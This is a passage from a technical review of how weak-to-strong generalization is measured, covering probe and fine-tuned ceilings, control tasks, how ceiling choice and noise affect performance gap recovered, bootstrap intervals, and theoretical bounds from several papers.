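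Probe students can also fail because the supervisor's errors are too easy to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this with SciQ, a set of science questions, and activations from a single mid-sized model. They trained supervisors on only the first *k* activations and gave students all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The students hardly improved on their supervisors. When Burns and colleagues instead made weak labels of the same overall accuracy by flipping true labels at random, the students did much better than their labels. An experimenter who trains both supervisor and student on the same model's activations should therefore expect a low PGR, which may be unrelated to the ceiling.

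### Why a probe ceiling can be too low or too high

A linear probe misses knowledge that the activations encode in a non-linear form. Suppose one activation is +1 or −1 depending on whether a review praises a film, and another is +1 or −1 depending on whether the review is sarcastic. If sarcasm reverses the meaning of the review, the two activations together determine the reviewer's real opinion, but a probe's flat boundary can get at most three of the four combinations right. A small neural network could get all four right from the same activations.

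A probe can also find information that the model does not use. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), linear probes on frozen language models did better than the models' own answers to questions about geometric relations. Correcting for the models' preference for certain answer words narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Fine-tuning with LoRA made the answers much better, but LoRA can change the activations as well as how the model turns them into answers. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the original model had the right information and only failed to express it. Similarly, the 10-point gap between probes and fine-tuning in the experiments of Burns and colleagues could reflect knowledge that the probe missed or something the model learned from the true labels.

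The opposite error occurs when the probe learns the task itself. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, gives an example from addition. A linear model can memorise the sums of pairs of digits, such as 1 and 7 giving 8, and this alone can give 50% validation accuracy on one digit of the answer. The activations only need to show which digits are in the problem, because the probe learns the sums from its labels.

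One check is to train another classifier on the same labels but give it only the raw input. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, both the probes and the LoRA models beat such a classifier when all were trained on the same small number of labels, which suggests that pretraining had given the models useful information about the relations. If the raw-input classifier had matched the probes, the probes' scores would have been little evidence about the model.

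These errors matter mainly when someone treats C as a measure of latent knowledge.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can learn from its labels alone. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe sorts words into 45 categories such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Pretraining cannot have taught the model these categories, so the probe has to memorise them. They then defined

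selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity could have reached its score largely by memorising. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

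The neural network scored 0.1 points higher but could memorise much more, which is a good argument for linear probes. Linear probes can also memorise a lot, though, since they scored 71.2% on a task with random answers.

For a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the choice is less clear. The simplest probe reached 89.0% and a network with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, which may mean that the simple probe missed information that ELMo held in non-linear form. But the network did slightly better on the control task than on the real one, so it may have learned the difference from its labels. (The text of the paper puts the simple probe's selectivity at 16.7, but according to the results table that figure belongs to a version with dropout, a method that randomly switches off inputs during training. Without dropout it was 6.6.)

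Hewitt and Liang also looked for ways to make probes more selective. Restricting the linear tagging probe to ten dimensions raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no task, where the probe already has just one direction, *v*, but a stronger penalty or fewer training examples might. Using fewer examples worked well for tagging but lowered accuracy considerably on the grammar task. It is therefore useful for a paper to plot C against the number of labels. If the ceiling is nearly as high with 400 labels as with 40,000, the probe is less likely to have learned the task from the labels.

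*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that performance on a control task's random labels depends only on the probe. It tests a method that trains a prompt to make the language model itself produce the category. This method scored 74.48% on a control task for tagging, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That made it the least selective method in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's proposed explanation is that the model's representations may also help with the control task.

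Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this objection. A probe can apply a memorised category only if the word can be identified from the activations. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer, 65.2% with its second layer, and 75.7% with a version of ELMo whose context-processing layers had random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on how easily words can be identified from the activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. It is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations. Barez and colleagues add that low selectivity means one cannot tell whether the probe used the information, not that the information is missing.

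Most weak-to-strong tasks have one label for a whole text, so an experimenter can't assign random labels to recurring words. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, instead shuffles all the labels, trains a probe on them and averages the result over ten repetitions. This is easy to do with any dataset, but shuffled labels give no information about the labels of new examples. On a balanced yes-or-no task, the control probe should therefore score about 50% on the test set however much it can memorise, so selectivity is roughly accuracy minus 50 points.

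A better control keeps some of the patterns a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising their position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers they focused on had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

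The same method would work for a probe ceiling on RAIL, the dataset in which people preferred the longer reply in only 34% of pairs. The experimenter would group the pairs by whether the first or second reply is longer, then shuffle the labels within each group, in both the training and test data. A control probe could then reach about 66% by always choosing the shorter reply, but no higher except by chance. If the real probe scored 80%, its selectivity would be 14 points, compared with about 30 if the experimenter had shuffled all the labels together.

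## How the choice of ceiling changes performance gap recovered

Suppose an experimenter has one supervisor, one student and two possible ceilings, C_A and C_B. The student's gain, S − W, is the same with either ceiling, so it cancels in the ratio of the two PGRs:

PGR under A / PGR under B = (C_B − W) / (C_A − W)

A reader who knows W and both ceilings can therefore convert a published PGR without knowing the student's score.

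Burns and colleagues reported three true-label averages for their language tasks: 82% for fine-tuning, 72% for a probe, and 78% for a probe on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels. Using each average as the ceiling shows how much the choice can matter. The other two scores in this example, W = 65% and S = 75%, are hypothetical.

| Ceiling | C | C − W | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% | 17 | 0.59 |
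| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then probe on true labels | 78% | 13 | 0.77 |
| Probe on true labels | 72% | 7 | 1.43 |

The student's performance gap recovered (PGR) is a little over 0.5 with the fine-tuned ceiling and above 1 with the probe ceiling. It exceeds 1 with the probe ceiling because a fine-tuned student can outperform a probe.

The size of the effect depends on the floor, W. Replacing the 82% ceiling with the 72% one multiplies PGR by about 1.5 when W is 50%, about 2.4 when W is 65%, and 6 when W is 70%. A ceiling that is too low therefore inflates PGR most for the strongest supervisors, which would exaggerate any reported rise in PGR with supervisor size.

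The conversion works only if S and W stay the same. If a paper reports one PGR using fine-tuning for all three scores and another using probes for all three, every score changes, and the reader needs all six to see why the PGRs differ.

### When a new ceiling can change the ranking

On a single task with a single ceiling, the difference between the PGRs of two methods is

PGR₁ − PGR₂ = (S₁ − S₂) / (C − W)

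On a single task, the method with the higher score also has the higher PGR, as long as C is above W. A higher ceiling makes the difference in PGR between two methods smaller, and a lower one makes it larger, but neither changes which method ranks first.

If each method has its own ceiling, a student with a lower score can have a higher PGR. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, one student scores 65% with a ceiling of 72%, and another scores 64% with a ceiling of 68%. Their PGRs are 42% and 50%, respectively. Separate ceilings are the right design when a method includes a training step that also helps a model trained on true labels.

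Averages over several tasks can also reverse, even if all the methods share the same ceilings. In this invented example, W is 60% on both tasks:

| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Mean PGR with ceilings of 90% and 90% | Mean PGR with ceilings of 80% and 68% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 75% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Method 2 | 69% | 66% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Method 1 leads by 6 points on task 1, and method 2 leads by 4 points on task 2. Mean PGR divides each lead by the gap between floor and ceiling on that task. With both ceilings at 90%, the gaps are equal, so method 1 has the higher mean PGR. With the lower ceilings, method 1's lead becomes 6/20, or 0.30, and method 2's becomes 4/8, or 0.50, so method 2 has the higher mean. Method 1 has the higher mean only if the gap on task 2 is more than two-thirds as wide as the gap on task 1.

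A reversal can happen only if each method wins on at least one task and the new ceilings change the gaps by different factors. The second condition probably holds whenever someone replaces fine-tuned ceilings with probe ceilings, because a linear probe suits some tasks better than others.

Medians can reverse as well, since the median of two values is their mean. Burns and colleagues report median accuracy and median PGR over their language tasks. The median PGR cannot be calculated by putting the median accuracies into the formula, because the median W, S and C may come from different tasks. Converting a median PGR to a different ceiling therefore requires the scores for every task.

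Dividing the total gain across tasks by the total gap ranks the methods the same way with either set of ceilings. In the example, method 1 gains 17 points in total and method 2 gains 15, so method 1 leads by 0.28 to 0.25 with the high ceilings and by 0.61 to 0.54 with the low ones. However, tasks with large gains in raw points dominate the result, which PGR was supposed to prevent.

Another option is to count wins, which gives the same result with any set of ceilings above the floors. In EleutherAI's experiments, adding the confidence loss to ordinary training improved results on 16 of 21 datasets. EleutherAI also ran two paired tests that account for the size of each difference, and found only weak evidence of an improvement, with one-sided p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. A sign test, which uses only the number of wins, would give about 0.013. The confidence loss seems to have won often but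 by small margins, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much weight the large differences get. EleutherAI tried three alternative losses, which is a reason for caution about the lowest of these p-values.

### The ImageNet experiment with more labels

Burns and colleagues' ImageNet experiment compares two students with different ceilings, and published scores can be used to test whether the students' order depends on how many labels the ceilings used. The students were two DINO models, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/8, a vision transformer. The experiment used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 40,000 to train the probes and 10,000 to test them. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each ceiling probe learned from about 40 true labels per class.

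Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the paper that introduced DINO, had already fitted probes to the same two models with ImageNet's full training set. That set has about 1.28 million labelled images, 32 times as many as the ceilings of Burns and colleagues used. Here is the PGR of each student with both ceilings, keeping AlexNet's 56.6% as the floor:

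| Student | S | C with 40,000 labels | PGR | C with the full training set | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% | 75.3% | 21.9% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% | 80.1% | 32.3% |

The order reverses. With 40,000 labels, ResNet-50 recovers more of its gap, and with the full training set, ViT-B/8 does. (The rounded accuracies give 57.7% for the first PGR. The published 57.8% presumably comes from unrounded ones.)

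The larger training set raises the ResNet-50 ceiling by 11.6 points and the ViT-B/8 ceiling by only 5.2. Other results from Caron and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained logistic regressions on 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet's labels, and accuracy was 55.1%, 67.8% and 72.1% with ResNet-50 and 64.5%, 72.2% and 75.7% with ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer. Cutting the labels from 100% to 1% lowered accuracy by 17 points with ResNet-50 and 11 with ViT-S/16. A likely reason is that ResNet-50 describes each image with 2,048 activations, compared with 384 for ViT-S/16 and 768 for ViT-B/8, so its probe has more weights to fit and needs more labels.

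The two sets of ceilings differ in the number of test images as well as the number of labels. Caron and colleagues tested on all 50,000 validation images, and Burns and colleagues tested on 10,000 of them. This should make little difference, because an accuracy of about 75% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of only 0.4 points.

The difference in training recipes is a bigger concern. Caron and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on randomly cropped and flipped images and tuned the learning rate for each model. Burns and colleagues trained for 20 epochs with ResNet-50 and 5 with ViT-B/8, at a fixed learning rate. Some of the increase in the ceilings must come from the better recipe.

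The reversal does not depend on it, though. Without cropping and flipping, the full-data probe on ResNet-50 reached 72.1%, which gives that student a PGR of 26%. The ViT-B/8 student's PGR would fall below 26% only if its ceiling were above 85%, but that ceiling was 80.1% even with the better recipe.

The 40,000-label ceilings are the right ones for measuring how much accuracy students lose by training on weak labels, because those probes trained on the same images as the students. The full-data ceilings come closer to the best accuracy a linear classifier can reach from the activations. Any conclusion from the original PGRs that a better strong model recovers a smaller share of its gap would depend on how many labels were used to train the ceiling probes.

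AlexNet, the weak supervisor, was trained on the full ImageNet training set, which has far more true labels than the ceiling probes were trained on. This helps explain why the gap for ResNet-50 was only 7.1 points.

Caron and colleagues also fine-tuned a related model, ViT-B/16, on all of ImageNet, and it reached 82.8%, compared with 78.2% for a probe. With AlexNet as the floor, switching from the probe ceiling to the fine-tuned one would multiply any PGR by 21.6/26.2, or 0.82. For ResNet-50, going from 40,000 labels to the full training set multiplied PGR by 0.38, so the number of labels mattered more here than the choice between probing and fine-tuning.

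### Random error in the three scores

Random error in the three scores carries over to PGR. If the errors are independent and small compared with the gap, then

variance of PGR = [σ_S² + PGR² σ_C² + (1 − PGR)² σ_W²] / (C − W)²

where each σ is the standard error of that score. The formula follows from how PGR responds to a small change in each score. One extra point of S raises PGR by 1/(C − W). One extra point of C lowers it by PGR/(C − W), and one extra point of W lowers it by (1 − PGR)/(C − W). Squaring these three effects, multiplying each by the variance of its score and adding them up gives the result.

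The ImageNet experiment has a fairly wide gap and a narrower one. An accuracy a measured on n images has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). The code that Burns and colleagues released tests the probes on 10,000 images but AlexNet on all 50,000, so AlexNet's accuracy, the floor, is more precise than the other two scores.

| Student | C − W | σ_S | σ_C | σ_W | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
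| ResNet-50 | 7.1 points | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 8.0 points |
| ViT-B/8 | 18.3 points | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 2.9 points |

The individual scores are about equally precise, but the PGR for ResNet-50 is almost three times as uncertain. With a gap of 1 point, a standard error of 0.5 points on each score, and a PGR of 50%, the standard error of PGR would be 61 points. The formula becomes unreliable when the gap is that small, because chance could easily push C below W.

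The instructions for the released code list results from a second run of the same experiment, with student scores of 61.9% for ResNet-50 and 66.6% for ViT-B/8, ceilings of 64.5% and 74.0%, and AlexNet again at 56.6%. PGR is therefore about 67% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/8, up from 58% and 42%. The 9-point change for ResNet-50 could be due to chance. The 16-point change for ViT-B/8 is about four times the standard error of the difference between two independent runs, so the settings probably differed as well. For example, the released code trains the probes on batches of 100 images, while the paper gives a batch size of 128. That difference alone seems unlikely to explain so large a change. ResNet-50 has the higher PGR in both runs, but using the full-data ceilings gives ViT-B/8 the higher PGR in both.

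The formula also shows which models are worth training with more seeds. When PGR is 10%, as it was for naive reward modelling, the ceiling's variance has a weight of only 1%, compared with 81% for the floor's and 100% for the student's, so more seeds for the ceiling would barely reduce the uncertainty in PGR. As PGR approaches 100%, the floor's weight approaches zero, and the ceiling has to be measured as precisely as the student.

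Averaging the scores over seeds before dividing is also better than averaging the PGRs of separate runs. Suppose the gain is 2 points in each of two runs, while the gap is 2 points in one and 6 in the other. The separate PGRs are 100% and 33%, which average 67%, but dividing the average gain by the average gap gives 50%. Noise in the gap inflates the mean of the separate PGRs because a gap that is too narrow by chance raises PGR more than a gap that is too wide by the same amount lowers it. The plotting code from Burns and colleagues avoids most of this problem by averaging the floor and ceiling over seeds first.

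### Tasks with almost no gap

A mean PGR divides each task's gain by its gap, C − W, before averaging, so the tasks with the narrowest gaps, which are also the noisiest, can dominate the mean. EleutherAI trained on 25 datasets and sensibly excluded four, OpenBookQA and three sets of ethics questions, because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all had an AUC above 0.999 on them. The gap on each was less than 0.001, so a difference of just 0.0005 between student and supervisor would have produced a PGR above 0.5.

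The safest rule for excluding tasks uses only W and C, and the experimenter sets it before seeing the students' results. A rule that also depended on S could remove the tasks on which the method did badly.

The plotting code of Burns and colleagues leaves out any pair of models whose ceiling is not above its floor, then takes the median of the remaining PGRs. The exclusion removes zero and negative denominators, but a pair with a gap of 0.1 points still counts. The median limits the effect of a few extreme values.

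With a rule like this, a new ceiling can change which pairs are in the summary. A pair whose supervisor scores 74% counts if the ceiling is 82% but not if it is 72%. Pairs with the strongest supervisors drop out first as the ceiling falls, so the medians under the two ceilings describe different sets of experiments. Isolating the ceiling's effect requires comparing the medians on pairs that count under both.

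### Resampling a shared test set

The variance formula assumes independent errors, but W, S and C normally come from the same test examples. If the test set contains many easy questions, all three scores rise, and much of the shared error cancels in S − W and C − W. Students also tend to repeat their supervisors' answers. Burns and colleagues found that naively fine-tuned students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The independent formula therefore usually overstates the uncertainty in PGR.

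A version that handles shared examples starts from three numbers for each test example. Let *w*, *s* and *c* be 1 if the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model answer it correctly, and 0 if they do not. Then calculate

d = s − (1 − PGR) × w − PGR × c

for each example. The standard error of PGR is approximately the standard deviation of *d*, divided by √n × (C − W), with C and W written as fractions. When all three models are right or all three are wrong, *d* is 0, so those examples add nothing to the uncertainty.

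On a hypothetical test set of 1,000 examples, the supervisor (W) scores 60%, the student (S) 66% and the ceiling model (C) 72%, so PGR is 50%. The formula that treats these scores as independent gives a standard error of 15 points. If the student gets right everything its supervisor does, and the ceiling model gets right everything the student does, only 12% of the examples separate the models and the standard error is under 5 points. Real models' correct answers overlap less neatly than this, so the true standard error would normally fall between the two.

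A paired bootstrap does the same job without assuming that the errors are small. The experimenter saves which test examples each model answered correctly and then repeats these steps several thousand times:

1. Draw examples at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. Recalculate W, S and C on that one sample.
3. Calculate PGR from the three new scores.

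The middle 95% of the resulting PGRs is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Using the same sample for all three models keeps their results paired. Drawing a separate sample for each would lose the overlap between their results and again treat them as independent. If C is at or below W in some samples, the gap between them is too small to estimate PGR reliably from this test set.

The resampling has to draw whole questions, so that related examples stay together. Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no examples by pairing each question with different answers, so one hard question could produce several linked errors. Drawing single examples would ignore those links and make the interval too narrow.

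To compare two methods, the experimenter should calculate the difference between their PGRs on each sample. A shift in W or C affects both PGRs at once, so the methods' intervals can overlap even if one method beats the other on nearly every sample.

The bootstrap measures only the variation from the choice of test examples, because the trained models stay the same. To include variation between training runs, the experimenter also has to draw seeds at random. Each student should be drawn together with the supervisor that labelled its data, because a bad supervisor run lowers W and also gives the student worse labels.

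## When the weakly supervised student reaches or passes the ceiling

Most theory on how close a student should come to its ceiling concerns models that predict a number, with squared error as the score. Let E_W, E_S and E_C be the mean squared errors of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, all measured against the true values. Lower is better, so PGR becomes

PGR = (E_W − E_S) / (E_W − E_C)

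The theories assume different ceilings, and only some of those ceilings allow a PGR above 1.

### A gain at least as large as the disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a strong model that keeps its pretrained representation frozen. Training only fits a head, the function that turns activations into a prediction, so the ceiling resembles a probe ceiling. Their main result needs these assumptions:

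- The allowed heads form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed heads is also allowed. Linear heads satisfy this.
- The student finds the allowed head that best fits the supervisor's predictions over the whole data distribution, as if it had unlimited examples.
- Some allowed head reproduces the true values exactly, so E_C is 0.

They assume nothing about the supervisor. Let D be the mean squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions, which they call the misfit. They proved that

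E_S ≤ E_W − D

The proof is geometric, with each function as a point and the mean squared difference between two functions as their squared distance. Training picks the point in the student's convex set that is closest to the supervisor. Because the truth is also in that set, the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from supervisor to truth (E_W) is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from student to supervisor (D) and from student to truth (E_S), so E_W ≥ D + E_S.

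With E_C at 0, dividing by E_W gives a bound on PGR:

PGR = (E_W − E_S) / E_W ≥ D / E_W

If the supervisor's error E_W is 0.40 and the misfit D is 0.24, PGR is at least 0.6. With unrestricted linear heads, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and PGR equals D/E_W. An experimenter can measure D without true labels, but needs them to measure E_W.

Disagreement with the supervisor does not always help the student. The bound holds because the student fits its supervisor as closely as its representation permits, so it does not cover a student that disagrees because of careless training. If the student can copy the supervisor exactly, D is 0 and the bound guarantees no improvement.

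Charikar and colleagues also proved a version of their result for an imperfect ceiling with error ε and a student trained on n examples. It adds terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4) to the bound on the student's error. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. If ε is 0.01, then √ε is 0.1, which is a quarter of a supervisor error of 0.40, ignoring constants.

In both versions, the ceiling is the best allowed head, so no student with the same representation and the same set of allowed heads can outperform it. An experimenter's ceiling is only the best model that one training recipe found with a limited number of labels, so a student can outperform it and have a PGR above 1.

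### PGR close to 1 with early stopping

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks in which the first layer's weights are random and only the second layer is trained. The supervisor has few units and learns from unlimited true labels, while the student has far more units and learns only from the supervisor's outputs.

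This student can copy its supervisor, so its gain over the supervisor depends on stopping training early. It learns the strongest patterns first, and the errors caused by the supervisor's small size are largely in weaker patterns, which it won't have learned if training stops in time. In simulations, students trained to convergence lost their advantage.

For networks with a standard activation function and suitable polynomial targets, Medvedev and colleagues proved that E_S/E_W approaches 0 as the supervisor grows, and hence that PGR approaches 1. The ceiling barely enters into this. Their equation for PGR starts with the usual definition and then replaces the ceiling's loss with 0:

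PGR = (E_W − E_S) / (E_W − E_C) ≥ (E_W − E_S) / E_W

The paper states that it does not carefully define or analyse the ceiling. It doesn't need to, because the inequality holds for any E_C from 0 up to E_W, as long as the student beats its supervisor. The result is therefore a PGR near 1 against a perfect ceiling, which is the hardest to reach. The same student could have a PGR above 1 against a worse ceiling.

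A PGR near 1 also requires a good supervisor here. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error, E_S, cannot shrink faster than roughly the square of the supervisor's error, E_W. On this scale, always predicting zero has an error of 1. If E_S were exactly E_W², PGR against a perfect ceiling would be 1 − E_W, or 0.99 for a supervisor error of 0.01 and 0.5 for an error of 0.5. The curve they fitted to one set of simulations, E_S = 1.18 × E_W^1.85, gives a PGR of about 0.70 when E_W is 0.2 and 0.35 when it is 0.5. Even these values are on the high side, because they use the best stopping time for each supervisor, which an experimenter could find only with true labels.

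### Which of the supervisor's errors the student keeps

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) defines its ceiling as a linear head on the strong model's frozen features, fitted to the student's own examples with true labels and a penalty on large weights. This is nearly the same as the probe ceiling an experimenter would build.

They showed that, for large samples, the mean squared difference between the student's and the ceiling's predictions is approximately

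‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

where *y* lists the true values of the n training examples. P_w keeps roughly the part of *y* that the weak model can express with its main features, so (I − P_w)*y* is what the supervisor gets wrong. P_s then keeps the part of those errors that the strong model can express. The student inherits that part, which holds it below the ceiling, and drops the rest.

In the worked example, the true value *y* follows a standard normal distribution. The strong model's features contain *y* itself, and the weak model's contain a noisy version of it. The supervisor predicts 0.6*y* plus noise. The student cannot express this noise with its main features, so the noise does not appear in its predictions on new examples. The student can easily express the shrinkage from *y* to 0.6*y*, and it retains that error. The supervisor's error is 0.40, the student's is 0.16 and the ceiling's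 is close to 0, so PGR is 0.6.

This student fits its supervisor's labels almost perfectly on the training examples. On held-out examples, the mean squared difference between the student's and supervisor's predictions is 0.24, which is exactly the student's gain. The misfit in the bound from Charikar and colleagues therefore has to be measured on held-out examples. On the training examples it would be near zero, and the bound would predict almost no gain.

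PGR also depends on the score used. Suppose the task were only to predict whether *y* is positive. The student's prediction, about 0.6*y*, nearly always has the right sign, and so does the ceiling's, while the supervisor is right about 78% of the time. PGR in accuracy is then about 1, though it is 0.6 in squared error for the same three models. A footnote by Medvedev and colleagues equates the loss and accuracy definitions, but they match only if the loss is the error rate. Bounds on PGR in squared error do not apply to the accuracy-based figures that most papers publish.

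Xue and colleagues also estimated the size of P_s(I − P_w) for real models, which can be done without labels. The estimate correlated strongly with the student's error across 150 small supervisors on molecular data and 50 on language tasks. It could therefore help in choosing a supervisor, but it does not predict PGR, which also depends on E_W and E_C.

### Checking that the student is really ahead

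As long as C is above W, the experimenter can check a PGR above 1 by comparing S with C directly, ignoring the uncertainty in W. This comparison depends only on the test examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 examples, only the student is right on 60 and only the ceiling model is right on 45. The student leads by 1.5 percentage points, but two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about 17% of the time.

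*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports exact paired tests of this kind. Its students learned only from the weak labels that a separate small network rated most reliable. On general-knowledge questions, the student scored higher than the ceiling in three of eight pairings of supervisor and student, but only one lead was statistically significant. On chess puzzles, the student had a significant lead in four of eight pairings. The student's average lead of 0.11 points over its ceiling in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* would need a similar test before anyone tried to explain it. Any such lead should also hold up across seeds.

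The percentages above 100 that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report in *Trust Functions* are values of "Recovery", not PGR. Recovery uses the untrained student's score as the floor instead of the supervisor's. In an experiment with a 13-billion-parameter student and ordinary weak labels, the supervisor scored 43.1% on the general-knowledge questions and the student scored 73.8% before any training. Recovery was 12%, but the same experiment's scores give a PGR of 83%.

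### When the ceiling is too low

If the lead is real, the ceiling is the first thing to check. It may be too simple a model, as in the earlier example where a fine-tuned student had a PGR of 1.43 against a probe ceiling. It may also have been trained badly. Yao and colleagues proved an extreme case in which a strong model without pretraining, trained on true labels, still performs worse than the weak supervisor because it never learns the relevant pattern among so many dimensions. PGR is meaningless in that case because C is below W. In less extreme cases, the experimenter can retune the ceiling. If C then rises above S, the original ceiling was too low.

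A ceiling can also be too low because it learned from less useful examples. In the chess experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave the ceiling model as many true labels as the student had weak ones, but without selecting the puzzles by reliability. They then trained another model on the student's own puzzles with the dataset's moves as labels, which amounts to a second ceiling. The supervisor scored 6.9%, which gives these PGRs:

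| Student | S | C, puzzles not selected | PGR | C, student's own puzzles | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.4% | 23.0% | 1.15 | 24.8% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.4% | 36.3% | 0.97 | 35.3% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 37.0% | 1.03 | 36.2% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 39.9% | 1.13 | 43.6% | 1.01 |

For the largest student, the choice of puzzles accounts for 3.7 points of its 4.2-point lead. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that selection is the main source of the gains. This conclusion fits the smallest and largest students, but not the 8B student, whose second ceiling is lower than its first.

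Their selection favoured easier puzzles, so they also tested whether difficulty alone could explain the benefit. They trained students with ordinary weak labels on randomly drawn puzzles that had the same mix of difficulty as the selected ones. Compared with a plain random sample, this helped the two smaller students but slightly hurt the two larger ones.

### When the true labels are wrong or noisy

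All four chess students beat even the second ceiling, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Replacing the supervisor's moves with the dataset's changed only 4.73% of the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked the supervisor's supposedly wrong moves with Stockfish, a chess engine. Stockfish rated many of them higher than the dataset's move, and 66.1% led to a winning mate. Some of the student's advantage could therefore come from better labels, although chance could also explain the smallest differences.

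Random noise in the true labels can have the same effect, because a supervisor that has learned from many noisy labels may average much of the noise away. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analysed this case for linear models on frozen features. The supervisor learns from n noisy true labels, and the student from N of the supervisor's labels. The relevant features of the weak and strong models span d_w and d_s dimensions, with an overlap of k. If both models can represent the truth almost exactly, so that noise is the only important source of error, then

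E_W = d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

E_S = [k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k)] / (n − d_w − 1)

E_C = d_s / (N + n)

with errors in units of the noise variance. The student keeps the supervisor's noise in the overlap, but outside it more examples average the noise away. From these errors, Dong and colleagues derived

PGR ≥ 1 − k/d_w − (d_s/N)(d_w − k)/d_w

With d_w at 200, d_s at 100 and N at 2,000, the bound is 0.90 if the overlap is 10 dimensions and 0.52 if it is 90. So a supervisor is more useful when its features differ from the student's, provided both sets of features suit the task.

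Under these formulas, PGR can also exceed 1. With an overlap of 10 and n also at 2,000, E_W is 0.111, E_S is 0.011 and E_C is 0.025, so PGR is 1.16. This ceiling is unusually strong because it learns from the true labels of both the supervisor's examples and the student's. The usual ceiling, trained on the student's examples alone, has an error of 0.05, which gives a PGR of 1.64. The student has a lower error than either ceiling because its training labels have an error of 0.111, while the ceiling's contain noise with a variance of 1. With 20,000 examples for the student and the ceiling, PGR falls to 0.99 for either ceiling, because the ceiling model can then average out the noise.

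These results suggest checking whether C rises when experts correct a sample of the training labels, or when the experimenter combines several people's labels for each example. A second check is to train the ceiling model on more labels, which should remove the student's lead if it comes from random noise, but not if it comes from systematic errors.

### Knowledge that the supervisor adds

A ceiling model trained on true labels can still miss questions that the supervisor answers correctly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) call what the supervisor has and the student lacks "complementary knowledge". They tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks from the original weak-to-strong study. On average, the supervisor scored 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 46% when calculated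 from these averages. The supervisor, the ceiling model or both were right on 89.2% of the examples. Goel and colleagues treat this figure as a better estimate of the true ceiling, and using it would lower PGR to 33%.

That estimate is too generous. The ceiling model missed 13.7% of the questions, and the supervisor got only about 21% of those right, or 2.9 percentage points. Because these are yes-or-no tasks, a coin flip would get half of the missed questions right, and combining it with the ceiling model would give about 93%. Reaching either combined accuracy would require knowing which answer to trust on each question.

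Goel and colleagues' main evidence that the student acquired complementary knowledge comes from the examples that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The student answered 42.2% of these correctly, which they say can only be due to knowledge from the supervisor. But two models trained on the same true labels with different seeds would also disagree on some examples. If a second ceiling model trained with a different seed also got about 42% of these examples right, the supervisor's knowledge would not be needed to explain the student's result.

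Other evidence in the paper fits their explanation better. The student gained more on tasks where its initial answers differed more from the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, so much of it may reflect that difference. The remaining relationship is consistent with Dong and colleagues' theory about feature overlap.

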